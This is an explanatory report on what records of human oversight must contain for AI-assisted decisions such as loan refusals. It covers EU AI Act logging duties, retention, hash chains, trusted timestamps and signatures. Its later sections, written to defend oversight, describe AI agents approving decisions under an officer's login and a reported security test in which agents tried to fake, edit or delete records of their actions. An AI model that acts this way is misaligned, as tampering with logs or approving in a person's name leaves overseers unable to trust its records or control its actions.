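Sometimes waiting for approval is more dangerous than acting. If a system detects signs that a thief is emptying a customer's account, the bank may need to freeze the account at once and have a person review the freeze afterwards. The bank can limit the harm of a mistaken freeze by having it end after 24 hours unless someone confirms it, but a freeze that stopped a real thief would also end if nobody reviewed it.

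The table applies the procedure to five decisions, on the assumption that the law permits each arrangement:

| Decision | What later correction cannot restore | Cost of waiting | Arrangement | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a mortgage to a house buyer | The house | Low until the seller's deadline | Prior approval | A second officer gets the file before the deadline |
| Refuse a remortgage | Some weeks of higher interest | Moderate, since the applicant could apply elsewhere | Later review, on request and by sample | The refusal stands until someone reviews it |
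| End a disability benefit | A home lost through unpaid rent | One or two further payments | Prior approval | The payments continue |
| Reject a job applicant | The post, once someone else has it | Low until interviews begin | Veto period that ends before interviews | The rejection goes out only if a reviewer was on duty |
| Freeze an account on suspicion of fraud | Missed bills and their consequences | The thief may take the money | Immediate freeze, with review within hours | The freeze ends after 24 hours |

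## What a record of human oversight must contain

In October 2028, an applicant whom the bank refused in March complains that nobody looked at her file. The bank can answer only with what it recorded at the time. Its records may show that the scoring system proposed a refusal and that a loan officer reviewed the proposal, but not whether he could have decided otherwise. That depends on what was on his screen, which buttons worked and how much time he had.

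### What the bank cannot rebuild later

By October, the bank can easily show that the system ran, because the score is still in its database. It may also find the officer's click. But it will have much more trouble establishing what he could see and do in March. If the developers have retrained the model since then, the same application may now score 612 instead of 580. If a language model wrote the explanation, running it again may produce different wording. The payslips may now appear beside the score, though in March the officer had to follow a link to see them. The table of staff permissions may list only what each officer is allowed to do today.

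The bank could rebuild much of this if it kept every old version of the model, the screen and the permissions, and recorded when each was in use. Saving a screenshot when the officer opens the file is simpler and doesn't depend on having every old version. The officer's memory is no substitute, because at 30 files a day he has read more than 3,000 since March.

Seck (2026), an independent researcher, similarly argues in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* that an explanation should record the reasoning as it occurred, not summarise it afterwards. Seck treats this as a requirement common to several sets of rules, including the EU AI Act. That overstates the law, because the Act's article on logs mentions events but not reasoning. The recommendation is still sound, because an officer who writes his reasons after an applicant complains may shape them to answer the complaint.

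### What the AI Act requires a system to log

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. It is a rule about how the provider builds the system, and it applies from the same dates as the other high-risk duties. The log must be able to cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or in which someone has substantially modified it
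- the provider's monitoring of the system after selling it
- the deployer's monitoring of the system in use

For credit scoring, the article does not list any fields. A log of every score, its time and the model version might serve all three purposes reasonably well. Even without an officer's name, such a log would show, for example, that scores for people who recently moved house fell sharply after an update.

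The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. The log must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. At the stadium that compares faces with a list of banned fans, the log must identify the two people who confirmed that the man at the entrance was on the list. The article does not require the log to include the pictures they compared on screen, or evidence that neither saw the other's answer.

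It also does not require a record of when each of them confirmed the match. The start and end times may not help, because a draft European standard defines operational use as the continuous period in which the system is active and identifying people, so one entry could cover the whole evening from five o'clock to eleven. The stadium needs separate entries to show that both people confirmed the match before the steward turned the man away.

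Articles 19 and 26(6) require the provider and the deployer each to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. This duty covers only logs under the organisation's control, so a bank whose supplier hosts the scoring system should secure a contractual right to copies. It also covers only logs that the system generates automatically, which arguably excludes the reasons an officer types in, even if the system stores them. A bank that deleted those reasons after a month might therefore comply with the Act but lose its best evidence of human review.

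### What the Spanish supervisor recommends

AESIA (2025) goes into more detail in its guide to records, which comes from the same pilot scheme as its guide to human oversight and is not binding either. Its general list of useful contents includes:

- a unique identifier, and links to related records
- the user or system that logged the event
- the date and time of each action
- the model's version and settings
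- the input data and their source
- the output, with any additional information that the system generated

The guide then applies the list to a system that assesses employees for promotion. The record includes who performed each action, such as reviewing a candidate's profile, and when. It also includes the assessors' scores and notes, the promotion decision and its justification. This is the guide's best model for recording a loan refusal because it covers the reviewer, the times, the reason and the outcome.

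The guide's section on human oversight is less useful. Its example is an insulin system, and the suggested fields are the time and amount of each dose, the patient's glucose level before and after, alerts, and other events such as a change in the prescribed dose. They do not include who confirmed a dose, although the agency's oversight guide has a doctor confirm each one. This is because AESIA ties the section to the deployer's duty to notice serious incidents, for which glucose levels matter more than the doctor's name. A designer who copied the fields because of the section's title would have no evidence of review.

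None of the guide's lists includes what the reviewer saw on the screen or what he was able to do, though its method for choosing fields can still lead a designer to include both. AESIA suggests reviewing each measure an organisation has taken against a risk and deciding whether some event should provide evidence of it. If the risk is automation bias and the measure is the officer's power to override the score, the bank needs an entry showing that he had that power, for example that the button for granting the loan was active when he opened the file.

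The agency recommends repeating this exercise periodically and whenever the system's context changes. It also recommends logging who accesses the records, with their permission level, their location and the time. A bank would want to know, for example, if a lending manager opened an officer's notes the day after a complaint arrived. The bank would need other tools, such as signatures, to show that nobody changed the notes.

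### Two logging standards, both unfinished

Technical standards could eventually settle what a log should contain. When the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC approved the first standard for the AI Act, on quality management, in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*.

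The European standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, is not finished. The draft went out for comment on 28 May 2026, and publication is planned for May 2027, according to CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*. An international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, is further along. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that it had just reached the final-draft stage, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) also lists its European version as a final draft. According to Smith, the international standard supplies the technical specification and the European standard connects it to the Act. A bank that buys a scoring system in late 2026 can ask which draft the provider follows, but following a draft creates no presumption of conformity with the Act.

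In the European draft, the traceability required by Article 12 means being able to reconstruct how the system was functioning. The logs should let an authority or the provider verify that the system was working like the version originally sold and within its intended purpose. Logs could meet that standard without recording anything about the loan officer.

Human oversight has its own draft standard, prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards body, took comments on it until 7 October 2026 (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). In December 2025, AESIA still listed logging and oversight as parts of a single draft. Separate documents make each subject easier to handle, but a provider's logging team could follow its own standard in full and assume that the oversight team was responsible for the reviewer's screen.

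The logging draft's definition of an "event" helps with veto periods because it includes an expected change that does not occur. If the bank holds a refusal overnight and nobody stops it, the log can include an entry such as "not opened, officer 231 on duty, period ended at 06:00". Without such an entry, the log would look the same whether the officer read the file and agreed or never opened it.

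The international draft, as reproduced in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), describes single entries in more detail. An entry can have a time, a source, an event type (such as a user's override), the data itself and a level of severity. People can create entries by hand, and an entry can be a screenshot, so the draft covers both the officer's typed reason and a picture of what he saw. This makes it broader than the Act's duty to keep automatically generated logs.

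VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German technology association that also sells AI consulting, describes three situations that trigger logging under this draft: routine operation, automated monitoring and human oversight, which it explains as interventions by users or operators. A bank that recorded only interventions would miss most reviews, because an officer who reads a file for twelve minutes and agrees with the refusal has not intervened. The system should also log when the officer opens a file and when he agrees.

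The draft also requires providers to document what happens if logging fails, for example because the memory is full. The bank should decide what happens to refusals during such a failure. The safest rule is to hold the letters, as the bank would if no officer were on duty, because without logs it could not show later that anyone had reviewed them.

### Whether a log can show that someone could intervene

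*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) argues that a log can satisfy Article 12 and still fail to support a finding about oversight under Article 14. Its argument starts from the definition that a record answers a yes-or-no question only if some procedure can work out the correct answer from the record's contents.

A log that records only that a refusal was proposed and permitted and the letter sent cannot show whether a person was able to stop it. Suppose the night officer could stop a refusal on Monday, but a software update disabled his button on Tuesday. The log contains the same entries for both nights: refusal proposed at 16:00, action permitted, letter sent at 06:00. More entries of the same kind would not reveal the difference, and neither would proof that nobody has altered the log, since it was accurate on both nights.

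Janssen concludes that a record can answer such questions only if it classifies events in the terms the law uses, such as whether a message contained protected data. It must also include the relation on which the answer depends. For the night officer, that is whether he had the authority to stop the refusal at that moment and how much time he had to use it.

In Janssen's main example, one AI agent is allowed to read confidential documents about a company takeover, and another is allowed to send messages to a trading desk. The log shows two permitted actions, but not whether information from the documents ended up in the message. The same problem arises when a language model reads an applicant's payslips for the scoring system. If the log contains the income figure but not where it came from, nobody can tell whether the officer saw the applicant's real income or a misreading of it.

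The logic is sound, but it assumes a log that lacks the relevant information, so its practical importance depends largely on how many real logs lack it. Janssen acknowledges that the criterion would be trivial if organisations' existing records already contained what it requires. The report proposes an experiment in which three panels of experts judge the same cases. The first panel would get a plain log, the second would also get a map of where information came from, and the third would get both plus legal categories. If the first panel did as well as the third, the criterion would be false or trivial. The experiment had not taken place when the report appeared in July 2026.

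Besides the log, the bank could give an investigator the duty roster, the mail server's settings and a dated history of permissions, which together would distinguish Monday from Tuesday. The argument still holds, because these documents supply the relation missing from the log. But the bank need not put everything in one file, as long as each document is dated and someone can match it to the case.

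The inference from a bare log to a breach of Article 14 is weaker. Article 14 concerns the whole period of use, so a supervisor might find the oversight effective from tests, training and the design of the screen, without asking whether a button worked on a particular night. Janssen's criterion excludes qualities that emerge only over many decisions, such as fairness, and effectiveness is partly such a quality. Janssen also rates as a contestable inference the claim that a bare log may satisfy Article 12 but fail to support oversight. The argument therefore shows that a bare log cannot prove that an officer could intervene in a given case, but not that a bank with such a log breaches Article 14.

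The argument is stronger under Article 22 of the GDPR, which Janssen's report does not discuss. Because that article applies to each decision, general evidence about training won't show that a person took part in a particular refusal.

For now, a log this thin can probably be enough for Article 12. One could argue that it breaches the article because the bank cannot properly monitor a system without knowing whether overrides work. But the monitoring that Article 12 refers to mainly concerns risks that the system presents, and the European draft standard interprets traceability in much the same way.

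A record that meets Janssen's criterion can still be misleading. Janssen points out that it may be false or incomplete, and even an accurate record may leave out the officer's workload. For example, a record may show that an officer had full authority and fourteen hours to stop a refusal, but if 200 other refusals were waiting, he may have had only a few minutes for this one. The record should therefore also include the number of waiting files.

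### A sample record for one refused loan

The following record is for a house buyer whose loan application the bank refused with a loan officer's prior approval. "Required" means the text of the AI Act makes the entry mandatory. "Recommended" means the Spanish guide to records includes it in its general list or in the promotion example. "Prudent" means neither source includes it, but the bank would be worse off without it in a dispute.

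| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Application 4417, mortgage for a house, seller waiting until 31 March 2028 | Recommended |
| Model version | Mortgage score 4.2, cut-off 600 | Recommended |
| Inputs and their sources | Income of 3,100 euros a month (payslips), one missed payment in June 2027 (credit file), 14 months in current job (application form) | Recommended |
| Output | Score 580, refusal proposed on 14 March at 16:00 | Required |
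| Output as displayed | Picture of the screen, with "refusal proposed" in red above the score and the payslips behind a link | Prudent |
| Explanation shown | "Missed payment in June 2027, short time in job" | Recommended |
| Reviewer | Officer 231, mortgage team | Recommended |
| Time opened | 15 March, 10:02 | Recommended |
| Documents opened | Payslips at 10:04, payment history at 10:09 | Recommended |
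| Options available | Refuse, grant up to 300,000 euros, ask for documents, or pass to a senior officer, with all buttons active | Prudent |
| Other files waiting | 17 | Prudent |
| Time decided | 15 March, 10:15 | Recommended |
| Reason | "Instalment would take 48% of income once the introductory rate ends. I gave the missed payment no weight." | Recommended |
| Outcome | Refusal confirmed, letter sent on 16 March at 06:00 | Recommended |

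Only the output is marked as required, and that is an interpretation. Article 12 names no fields for credit scoring, but a scoring system would be hard to monitor if its log left out the scores. For a biometric match, the Act would also require the identity of the reviewers. The three prudent entries show what the officer could see and do. Without them, a reader of the record could not tell whether he had the power to grant the loan.

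The officer types only the reason, and the system records everything else, which saves him time and keeps him from filling gaps from memory later. His reason is useful because it includes the instalment's share of the applicant's income, which the explanation on his screen did not mention. If he had written "missed payment, short time in job", he might have copied it from the screen without opening the payslips.

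The bank should ask the officer for a reason whether he agrees with the system or overrides it. If it asks only about overrides, most reviews will have no recorded reason. An officer who must write 30 reasons a day may start pasting the same sentence, but the bank can search for identical reasons and ask him about them.

The thirteen minutes between opening the file and deciding do not prove that the reviewer was reading, since he could have been on the phone. The times when he opened the payslips and the payment history make it more likely that he studied them, but no log can record whether he was paying attention.

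If the applicant asks for a review on 20 March, the second officer should create a new record linked to this one and leave the original unchanged. He will have information that officer 231 did not have, such as the applicant's explanation of the missed payment. If he then grants the loan, the two records together show what changed. If he edited the first record instead, it would look as though officer 231 had ignored that information.

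### How long to keep the record

Six months is too short for the applicant who complains in October. The score dates from 14 March, so a bank that keeps its logs for only the minimum period could delete them in mid-September. Some errors take much longer to find. The bank may need two years of comparing predictions with repayments to discover that its model wrongly marked down people who had taken parental leave.

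Where a provider has identified a risk of irreversible harm, the European draft standard requires logs to be kept until someone can identify the harm and attribute it, according to CEN. For a buyer who lost a house, that could mean keeping the log until the bank finds the fault in the model. The requirement does not cover harm that the provider did not foresee, and the draft may still change.

The GDPR, by contrast, lets an organisation keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as its purposes require. The sample record describes the finances of a woman who never became a customer, and each extra year gives a thief or a curious employee more time to find it. The AI Act does not override this limit. Its six-month minimum applies unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise.

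The GDPR sets no fixed retention period, so it is unlikely to require the bank to keep the record of a loan refusal for less than six months, but the bank needs a reason for every month beyond that. The applicant's right to sue until March 2031 is a good reason, if national law gives her three years, while the mere possibility of needing the record is a poor one. The bank should therefore find out how long applicants have to complain or sue in each country where it lends.

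Under Articles 19 and 26(6), financial institutions that must follow EU rules on internal governance keep the logs as part of the documents that financial services law requires. The articles do not state whether the six-month minimum still applies to these logs. A cautious bank would keep them for at least six months and check whether financial services law requires longer.

AESIA advises that someone must authorise and document every deletion, and that an organisation must not destroy records involved in legal proceedings until someone authorises it. The deletion note should contain only the case number, the date and the name of the person who authorised it, because if it summarised the deleted file, the organisation would still be keeping the data.

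The conflict becomes easier to manage if the bank keeps the parts of the record for different periods:

- **The case record**, with the applicant's name, the picture of the screen and the officer's reason. The bank keeps it until the time for complaints and lawsuits has passed, or until an open dispute ends.
- **A de-identified copy for analysis**, with the score, the model version, the decision and a category for the reason, such as "parental leave". It can last as long as the bank needs it to check the model. The typed reasons should stay out, because they often reveal who the applicant is.
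- **The history of the system**, with old model versions, cut-offs, screen designs and permission rules. It contains little personal data, so the bank can keep it at least as long as the last case record that depends on it.

The de-identified copy cannot help the applicant, because it does not show which case is hers. It may still not be anonymous. If it includes occupations, and she was the only violin maker in a small town to apply for a mortgage that year, her neighbours could recognise her.

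The bank can also hold less data by linking to the payslips in the loan file instead of copying them into the oversight record. The payslips and the record must then have the same deletion date. If the payslips are deleted first, the record may show that the officer opened two payslips at 10:04, but nobody can check what was in them.

The record also contains personal data about the officer. It shows when he opened each file and how long he took, which a manager could use to rank officers by speed. Such rankings would discourage the careful reading the record is supposed to document. The sample record therefore identifies him by staff number. The bank can keep the matching list of names separately and give access only to people who investigate complaints or check the system. It must keep the list as long as the records, because officer 231 may have left the bank by the time someone asks who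 he was.

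## Proving when the review happened and who did it

An auditor who reads the sample record for application 4417 will ask whether the approval came before the refusal took effect, and whether officer 231 gave it himself. According to the record, he decided at 10:15 on 15 March and the letter left at 06:00 on 16 March. Both times came from the bank's own computers, and the bank could have changed them since. The staff number came from a login that a colleague may have used.

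### When two clocks cannot prove an order

Computer clocks drift. A clock that runs fast by 20 parts in a million, which is common for the quartz in an office computer, gains about 1.7 seconds a day, or some 50 seconds a month, if nothing corrects it. Computers therefore regularly correct their clocks against a reference server, but a small error always remains. The bank can't know the exact error at a given moment, only a bound on it, for example that the clock is never more than one second off.

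If two events are recorded on different machines, their recorded times prove the order only if they differ by more than the sum of both clocks' error bounds. Suppose the bank sends a refusal as soon as the officer approves it. His workstation records the approval at 10:15:00.0, the mail server records the letter at 10:15:00.5, and each clock may be off by one second. If the workstation's clock is a second slow and the server's is a second fast, the letter left 1.5 seconds before the approval, so the records don't prove which came first. If the server had recorded the letter at 10:15:03.0, the three-second gap would exceed the combined error of two seconds, and the approval must have come first.

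For application 4417 the gap is nearly 20 hours, so a timing error of a second or even a minute is harmless. Such an error matters when an action follows an approval almost immediately, as when a steward turns a man away moments after the second person confirms the match, or an AI agent acts on the officer's click.

The end of summer time can put log entries out of order by much more than a second. Suppose an officer approves a refusal at 02:40 on the night the clocks go back, and the server sends the letter half an hour later, at 02:10 by the new time. A log in local time would show the letter leaving before the approval. The bank avoids this by recording Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) and converting it to local time only for display. An administrator can also set a clock wrongly on purpose, so the log should record every clock adjustment.

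### Linking the commitment to the approval

The bank can prove the order without relying on clocks if the log entry for the commitment includes the approval's identifier and hash. A hash is a short string, often 64 characters, that a standard formula calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a modern formula, nobody knows a practical way to create a second file with the same hash.

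When the officer confirms the refusal, the system saves his approval as record A-4417 and calculates its hash, say "9f3c…". The mail server then logs "letter for 4417, approval A-4417, hash 9f3c…". Nobody could have calculated that hash before the approval record was complete, so the record must have existed before the log entry, whatever the two systems' clocks showed.

This works only if the approval record contains something nobody could have known in advance. If it contained only "officer 231 confirms the refusal of 4417", a programmer could calculate the hash the day before. The system can prevent this by generating a long random number when the officer confirms and including it in the record.

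The server must also write its line before it sends the letter. Otherwise, the hash proves only that the approval came before the line. One remedy is to print the hash at the foot of the letter. The letter then cannot be older than the approval record, and the applicant holds a copy of the hash that the bank cannot change.

The same method can tie the approval to what the officer approved. If the approval record includes the hash of the picture of his screen, the bank cannot later pair his approval with a different picture.

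### Making the system check before it acts

These entries show afterwards that an approval existed. The mail server can also check for one before it sends anything. In *Guarded Commits*, Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) develop this idea into a general design for work that language models do with human approval. They observe that the person who approved a change to a program used to be logged in with the right to make it, so the approval and the change happened together. Now an AI agent may hold that right while a person reviews the change on another screen, so the agent can make the change without approval.

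In their design, only one small program holds the password or key needed for the irreversible action. It acts only if the approval record meets four conditions:

- The record covers the route that this case actually took through the process.
- The person decided under the version of the rules that the system fixed at the start of the case.
- The item about to go out has the same hash as the item that the person approved.
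- If the system reused an earlier decision or applied an automatic rule instead of asking a person, it passed the checks for doing so.

The mail server could do this in the loan case. Suppose the officer approves a refusal letter, and a colleague later changes the template so that the letter gives a different reason. The new letter has a different hash, so the server holds it and returns the case to the officer.

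A lender should leave out the option in the fourth condition. If the system refused a second applicant by reusing the officer's decision about someone with identical figures, nobody would have considered the second applicant, so the refusal would be solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR.

Bindschaedler and colleagues show that the design is feasible, but not that it works better than existing approval systems. They rebuilt approval records from 271,035 public records of code reviews, translations and writing suggestions. In all 252,386 cases where the data included the approved item, the recalculated hash matched the stored one. Their program for checking that a workflow contains the required approvals also correctly classified 999 artificial workflows. However, none of the public data included proof of the reviewers' credentials. The design also allows only one decision-maker per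 approval, so a stadium that needs two people to confirm a face match would have to extend it.

Without a check of this kind, an approval record does not prove that the system followed the recorded decision. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) found public workflows that carried out an action after a person had rejected it.

### Hash chains

The bank keeps all these records itself and could rewrite them. After the applicant complains in October, a manager might add an approval to a refusal that nobody reviewed in March, and calculating matching hashes would take him a moment. A hash chain makes such a change harder, because each log entry includes the hash of the one before:

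1. The system writes entry 871, "officer 231 confirmed the refusal of 4417", and calculates its hash.
2. It writes entry 872, about another applicant, and includes the hash of entry 871.
3. It calculates the hash of entry 872, which now depends on entry 871 as well, and includes it in entry 873.

An auditor recalculates every hash and compares it with the copy stored in the next entry. If the manager changes entry 871, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 872. If he updates that copy, the hash of entry 872 changes too and no longer matches the copy in entry 873, so he has to rewrite every later entry.

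Someone at the bank who changes a log entry can recompute all the later hashes in seconds. They could also delete the last twenty entries, and the remaining hashes would still match. A hash chain therefore protects the log against the bank itself only if someone outside the bank's control has a copy of a recent hash.

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes such a log for AI agents but reports no tests of the design. According to the paper, entries need sequence numbers so that an auditor notices a gap, and the organisation must fix the format of a record before hashing it. If one program writes "10:15" and another "10:15:00", the same record gives two different hashes, and an auditor cannot tell harmless reformatting from tampering.

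Brömme would keep sensitive content out of the chain and include only its hash. This also reduces the conflict between a lender's permanent log and its duty to delete personal data. The bank can delete the applicant's case record when its retention period ends without breaking the chain, which holds only the hash. But someone who guesses the contents of a short record can check the guess by hashing it and comparing the result with the hash in the chain. The random number in the approval record prevents this if the bank deletes that number along with the rest.

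A chain shows the order in which the system wrote its entries, which can differ from the order of events. If a network fault delays the officer's approval by forty seconds, the approval may appear in the chain after entries about later events. The bank still needs the approval's hash in the commitment entry to show that the letter depended on the approval.

### Digital signatures

A digital signature ties an entry to the holder of a secret key. The officer might carry his key on a card. When he confirms a refusal, the card combines the key with the entry's hash to produce the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key signed that exact entry, and a certificate links the public key to the officer's name. A manager who controls the log but lacks the card cannot add an approval signed by officer 231.

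The protection a signature gives depends on where the signing key is stored. Some systems sign every entry with a single key on the server, which shows that the server accepted the entry but not who was at the keyboard. If the officer's key is stored on his computer, any program that runs under his login may be able to use it.

### Trusted timestamps

A trusted timestamp brings in an independent party, which confirms that data existed in a given form at a given time. The usual method is an internet standard known as RFC 3161, which Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, define. The bank could use it like this:

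1. Its server sends the hash of the newest log entry to a time-stamping authority, with a random number.
2. The authority adds the time and a serial number, signs the result and returns it. The bank does not send the record itself, so the authority learns nothing about the applicant and does not check whether the record is true.
3. The server checks the signature, checks that the reply contains the hash and the random number it sent, and stores the reply. The random number shows that the reply is new and not a copy of an old one.
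4. Years later, an auditor recalculates the hash from the log and compares it with the one in the timestamp.

Each entry in the chain depends on all the earlier ones, so one timestamp on the newest entry covers the whole log up to that point. If the bank rewrote its March entries in October, the log would no longer match the March timestamps. The bank should obtain timestamps at fixed intervals, for example every night, so that an auditor notices if one is missing.

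Timestamps also help auditors check old signatures. Suppose officer 231 leaves in June and the bank cancels his certificate. An auditor who finds his signature on a March approval needs to know that he signed before the cancellation, and a timestamp from March shows that he did.

A timestamp proves that data existed by a given time, but it is easy to misread as the time of the event the data describes. Suppose a letter goes out at 06:00 without approval. The officer approves it at 07:55, and the bank gets a timestamp for the approval at 08:00 and one for the entry about the letter at 09:00. Both timestamps are accurate, but an auditor who compares them will conclude that the approval came before the letter.

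The bank therefore needs to obtain the timestamp for the approval before the letter leaves. If the server sends all letters at six in the morning, a single timestamp at midnight covers the previous day's approvals, but if each letter leaves as soon as it is approved, each approval needs its own timestamp. Sorge and Leicht (2022), who compare EU time stamps with blockchains, write that obtaining one can take only seconds.

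Authorities' clocks have error bounds too, and a timestamp can include its error bound. Adams and colleagues apply the same rule as for the bank's clocks, so two timestamps normally prove which was issued first only if they differ by more than the sum of their error bounds. An authority can also mark its timestamps to show that their times always give the correct order, however small the gap.

### The EU's presumption of accuracy

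Under Article 41 of the eIDAS Regulation, the EU's 2014 law on electronic identification and trust services, a court must presume that a qualified timestamp shows the correct date and time and that nobody has altered the timestamped data. A timestamp is qualified if it meets the regulation's requirements and comes from a provider that a national supervisor has approved. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, notes in its guidance that the presumption applies throughout the EU. The United Kingdom kept the same rule after leaving the EU, in its version of the regulation's chapter on *Trust Services*.

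Suppose the applicant claims in court that the bank fabricated the approval in October. If the bank has a qualified timestamp from March, she has to produce evidence that the timestamp is wrong. The court cannot reject an ordinary timestamp just because it is electronic or not qualified, but the bank has to convince the court that the timestamp is reliable.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1929* (2025) lists the technical standards a provider can follow to be presumed to comply with the requirements for qualified timestamps. They include the RFC 3161 protocol, and the provider must keep its signing keys in certified secure devices. A bank that buys timestamps should ask whether they are qualified, because many services that use the protocol are not.

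The presumption covers the time in the timestamp but not the times stated in the record. If an officer confirms a refusal at 10:15 but enters 09:00 as the time of his review, a timestamp at 10:16 shows only that a record containing "09:00" existed at 10:16. Timestamping the record sooner reduces the scope for entering a false time.

Sorge and Leicht think that blockchains, which keep data unchanged and in order, can to some extent serve as electronic timestamps. But Brömme points out that the order on a blockchain can depend on fees and on how the network groups transactions, rather than on what happened first in the bank. Since its amendment in 2024, the eIDAS Regulation has also included a presumption that the entries in a qualified electronic ledger are in the correct order. For a bank with a single log, buying timestamps is probably simpler.

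### What other regulators require

The general text of the EU AI Act doesn't require hash chains, signatures or trusted timestamps, and Article 12, which covers logs, sets no limit on clock error. A bank could probably comply with Article 12 while keeping its logs in an ordinary database that its administrators can edit, but it would find it harder to convince anyone that they hadn't edited the logs.

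Drug companies in the United States have had more specific rules since 1997, in Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. When a quality manager approves a batch of tablets on screen, the system must automatically record the date and time of the entry, and later changes must not hide what was recorded before. The signed record must show the manager's printed name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review or approval. Recording the meaning would help a bank too, because a click on "confirm" could mean that the officer agrees or only that he has seen the file.

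Part 11 also requires each signature to be linked to its record, so that nobody can copy it to another record by ordinary means. Each signature must belong to one person, and the company may not reassign it. Where appropriate, the system must enforce the permitted order of steps, much like the check Bindschaedler and colleagues propose. Part 11 doesn't limit clock error or require hash chains or outside timestamps. It mentions digital signature standards only as an additional measure for systems where the people responsible for the records do not control access. The US Food and Drug Administration said in 2003 guidance that it intended to use discretion in enforcing the audit trail provision, but companies still had to follow other drug rules on dating and documenting their work.

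In the EU, Annex 11 to the guidelines on good manufacturing practice covers computerised systems in drug production. Under the 2011 version, systems should record who entered, changed, confirmed or deleted data, and when. Electronic signatures should be permanently linked to their record and include the date and time. Whether a system also needs a full trail of changes depends on a risk assessment.

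In July 2025 the European Commission published drafts of a stricter Annex 11 and a new Annex 22 on AI. The draft Annex 11 treats shared accounts as a violation of data integrity unless they are read-only. The draft Annex 22 would restrict critical uses to models that do not change during use and always give the same output for the same input, which would rule out generative AI for those uses. Under this draft, a manufacturer that tests a model less thoroughly because a person makes the decision with the model's help should keep records of what that person does. Depending on the risk, this may mean checking every output. Manufacturers should check whether final versions have replaced these drafts.

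Only the trading rules set a numerical limit on clock error. Trading venues and their members have had to follow a new EU regulation on business clocks since 2 March 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Technical standards on consolidated tape under MiFIR published in OJ* (2025). The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/…* (2025) allow firms that use high-frequency trading a maximum difference of 100 microseconds from UTC. They allow one second for voice trades, quotes that need a human response, and negotiated trades.

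The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… supplementing Regulation (EU) No 600/2014* (2025) explains in its preamble that, where people make the trades, a more precise clock would not necessarily make the record more meaningful, because people take time to agree on a trade and some time passes before the system records it. It adds that several events are less likely to fall within the same second.

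A clock accurate to one second is precise enough to record when a loan officer decides, because he could not say to the second when he made up his mind. It is not precise enough to prove that his click came before a letter that left half a second later, because that depends on the order of events on two machines. To prove that order, the bank needs the approval's hash rather than a more accurate clock.

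The trading rules also require firms to document the exact point at which their systems apply timestamps, and to check every year that their clocks still comply. Lenders could copy both practices. A system might timestamp an approval when the officer clicks or when the database receives it, and during a network fault those times could be minutes apart. Many large banks already meet these rules on their trading floors, so their lending departments could ask the colleagues who maintain those clocks for help.

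### Who really gave the approval

Attribution means evidence that ties an action to a named person, or to an identified system and version. A login is weak evidence if other people or programs can use it, as in these four situations:

| Situation | What the log shows | What the bank should record |
|---|---|---|
| Four officers share the login "mortgage-team" | The team | A personal account for each officer, and a PIN at each approval |
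| A deputy uses an absent officer's password | The absent officer | The deputy's own account, and the scope and dates of the delegation |
| A supplier's engineer releases letters that are stuck in a queue | "Support" | A named account, which the bank opens for the repair and closes afterwards |
| An AI agent works under an officer's login | The officer | The agent's own identity and version, and who started it |

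**Shared accounts** don't identify the reviewer, though they are convenient when officers take turns at one computer. The duty roster may narrow a disputed decision to four people, but it can't show which of them made the entry. Personal accounts alone don't solve the problem, because an officer may leave his screen unlocked when he goes to lunch. To address this, Part 11 requires two proofs of identity, such as a user name and a password, at the first signature in a session and at least one at each later signature. For a loan officer with 30 refusals a day, typing a PIN 30 times is a small burden.

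**Delegated approvals** need a record of the delegation as well as of the decision. Suppose officer 231 may grant loans of up to 300,000 euros and hands his cases to a deputy for two weeks. The record should name the deputy and show who delegated the power, for which period and up to what amount. An auditor can then see whether the deputy had the power to grant the loan or could only confirm the refusal. When a manager decides by telephone and an assistant enters the decision, the system should record that the assistant entered it and ask the manager to confirm it under her own login, so that it is clear whose involvement counts.

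**Vendor staff** may be able to act in the bank's system without anyone at the bank noticing. For example, a vendor's engineer may restart a queue after a breakdown and release 50 refusals, some of which no officer has reviewed yet. The log shows 50 letters sent under the account "support". The bank can prevent this by not giving that account the power to release letters. Its contract should also require the vendor to use named accounts and to tell the bank on request who used them, since the engineer may have changed jobs by the time the bank asks. A bank that has an outside company review refusals needs the same clause for the reviewers, because it must be able to show that they had the necessary competence and authority.

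**AI agents** are the hardest case. If an officer lets an agent work in his browser, the agent may be able to open a file, wait a few minutes, type a reason and click "confirm". The agent's log entries would look the same as his own. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn of a similar problem with coding agents, which often run where they can reach the user's passwords and keys.

The bank should therefore give each agent its own account, without the right to approve refusals. It can also make approval require an action that software cannot perform, such as touching a physical security key. This shows that a person was there, though he may have touched the key because the agent told him to.

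The agent must also be unable to tamper with the log. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security test, and according to the outside investigation that Brömme summarises, they also tried to fake, edit or delete records of what they had done. Brömme concludes that evidence about agents should not depend only on records in an environment the agents can influence. A lender can do this by immediately sending each log entry to a separate system that neither the agent nor the lending department can write to directly.

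### What an unaltered record cannot show

Hashes and timestamps protect a false record as well as a true one. If a faulty or manipulated program writes "officer 231 confirmed" when nobody did, and the system hashes that entry and obtains a timestamp, the entry will pass every later check of its hash and timestamp. If officers must sign each confirmation with a key that the program cannot use, the false entry will lack a valid signature, but an auditor will notice only by checking for one.

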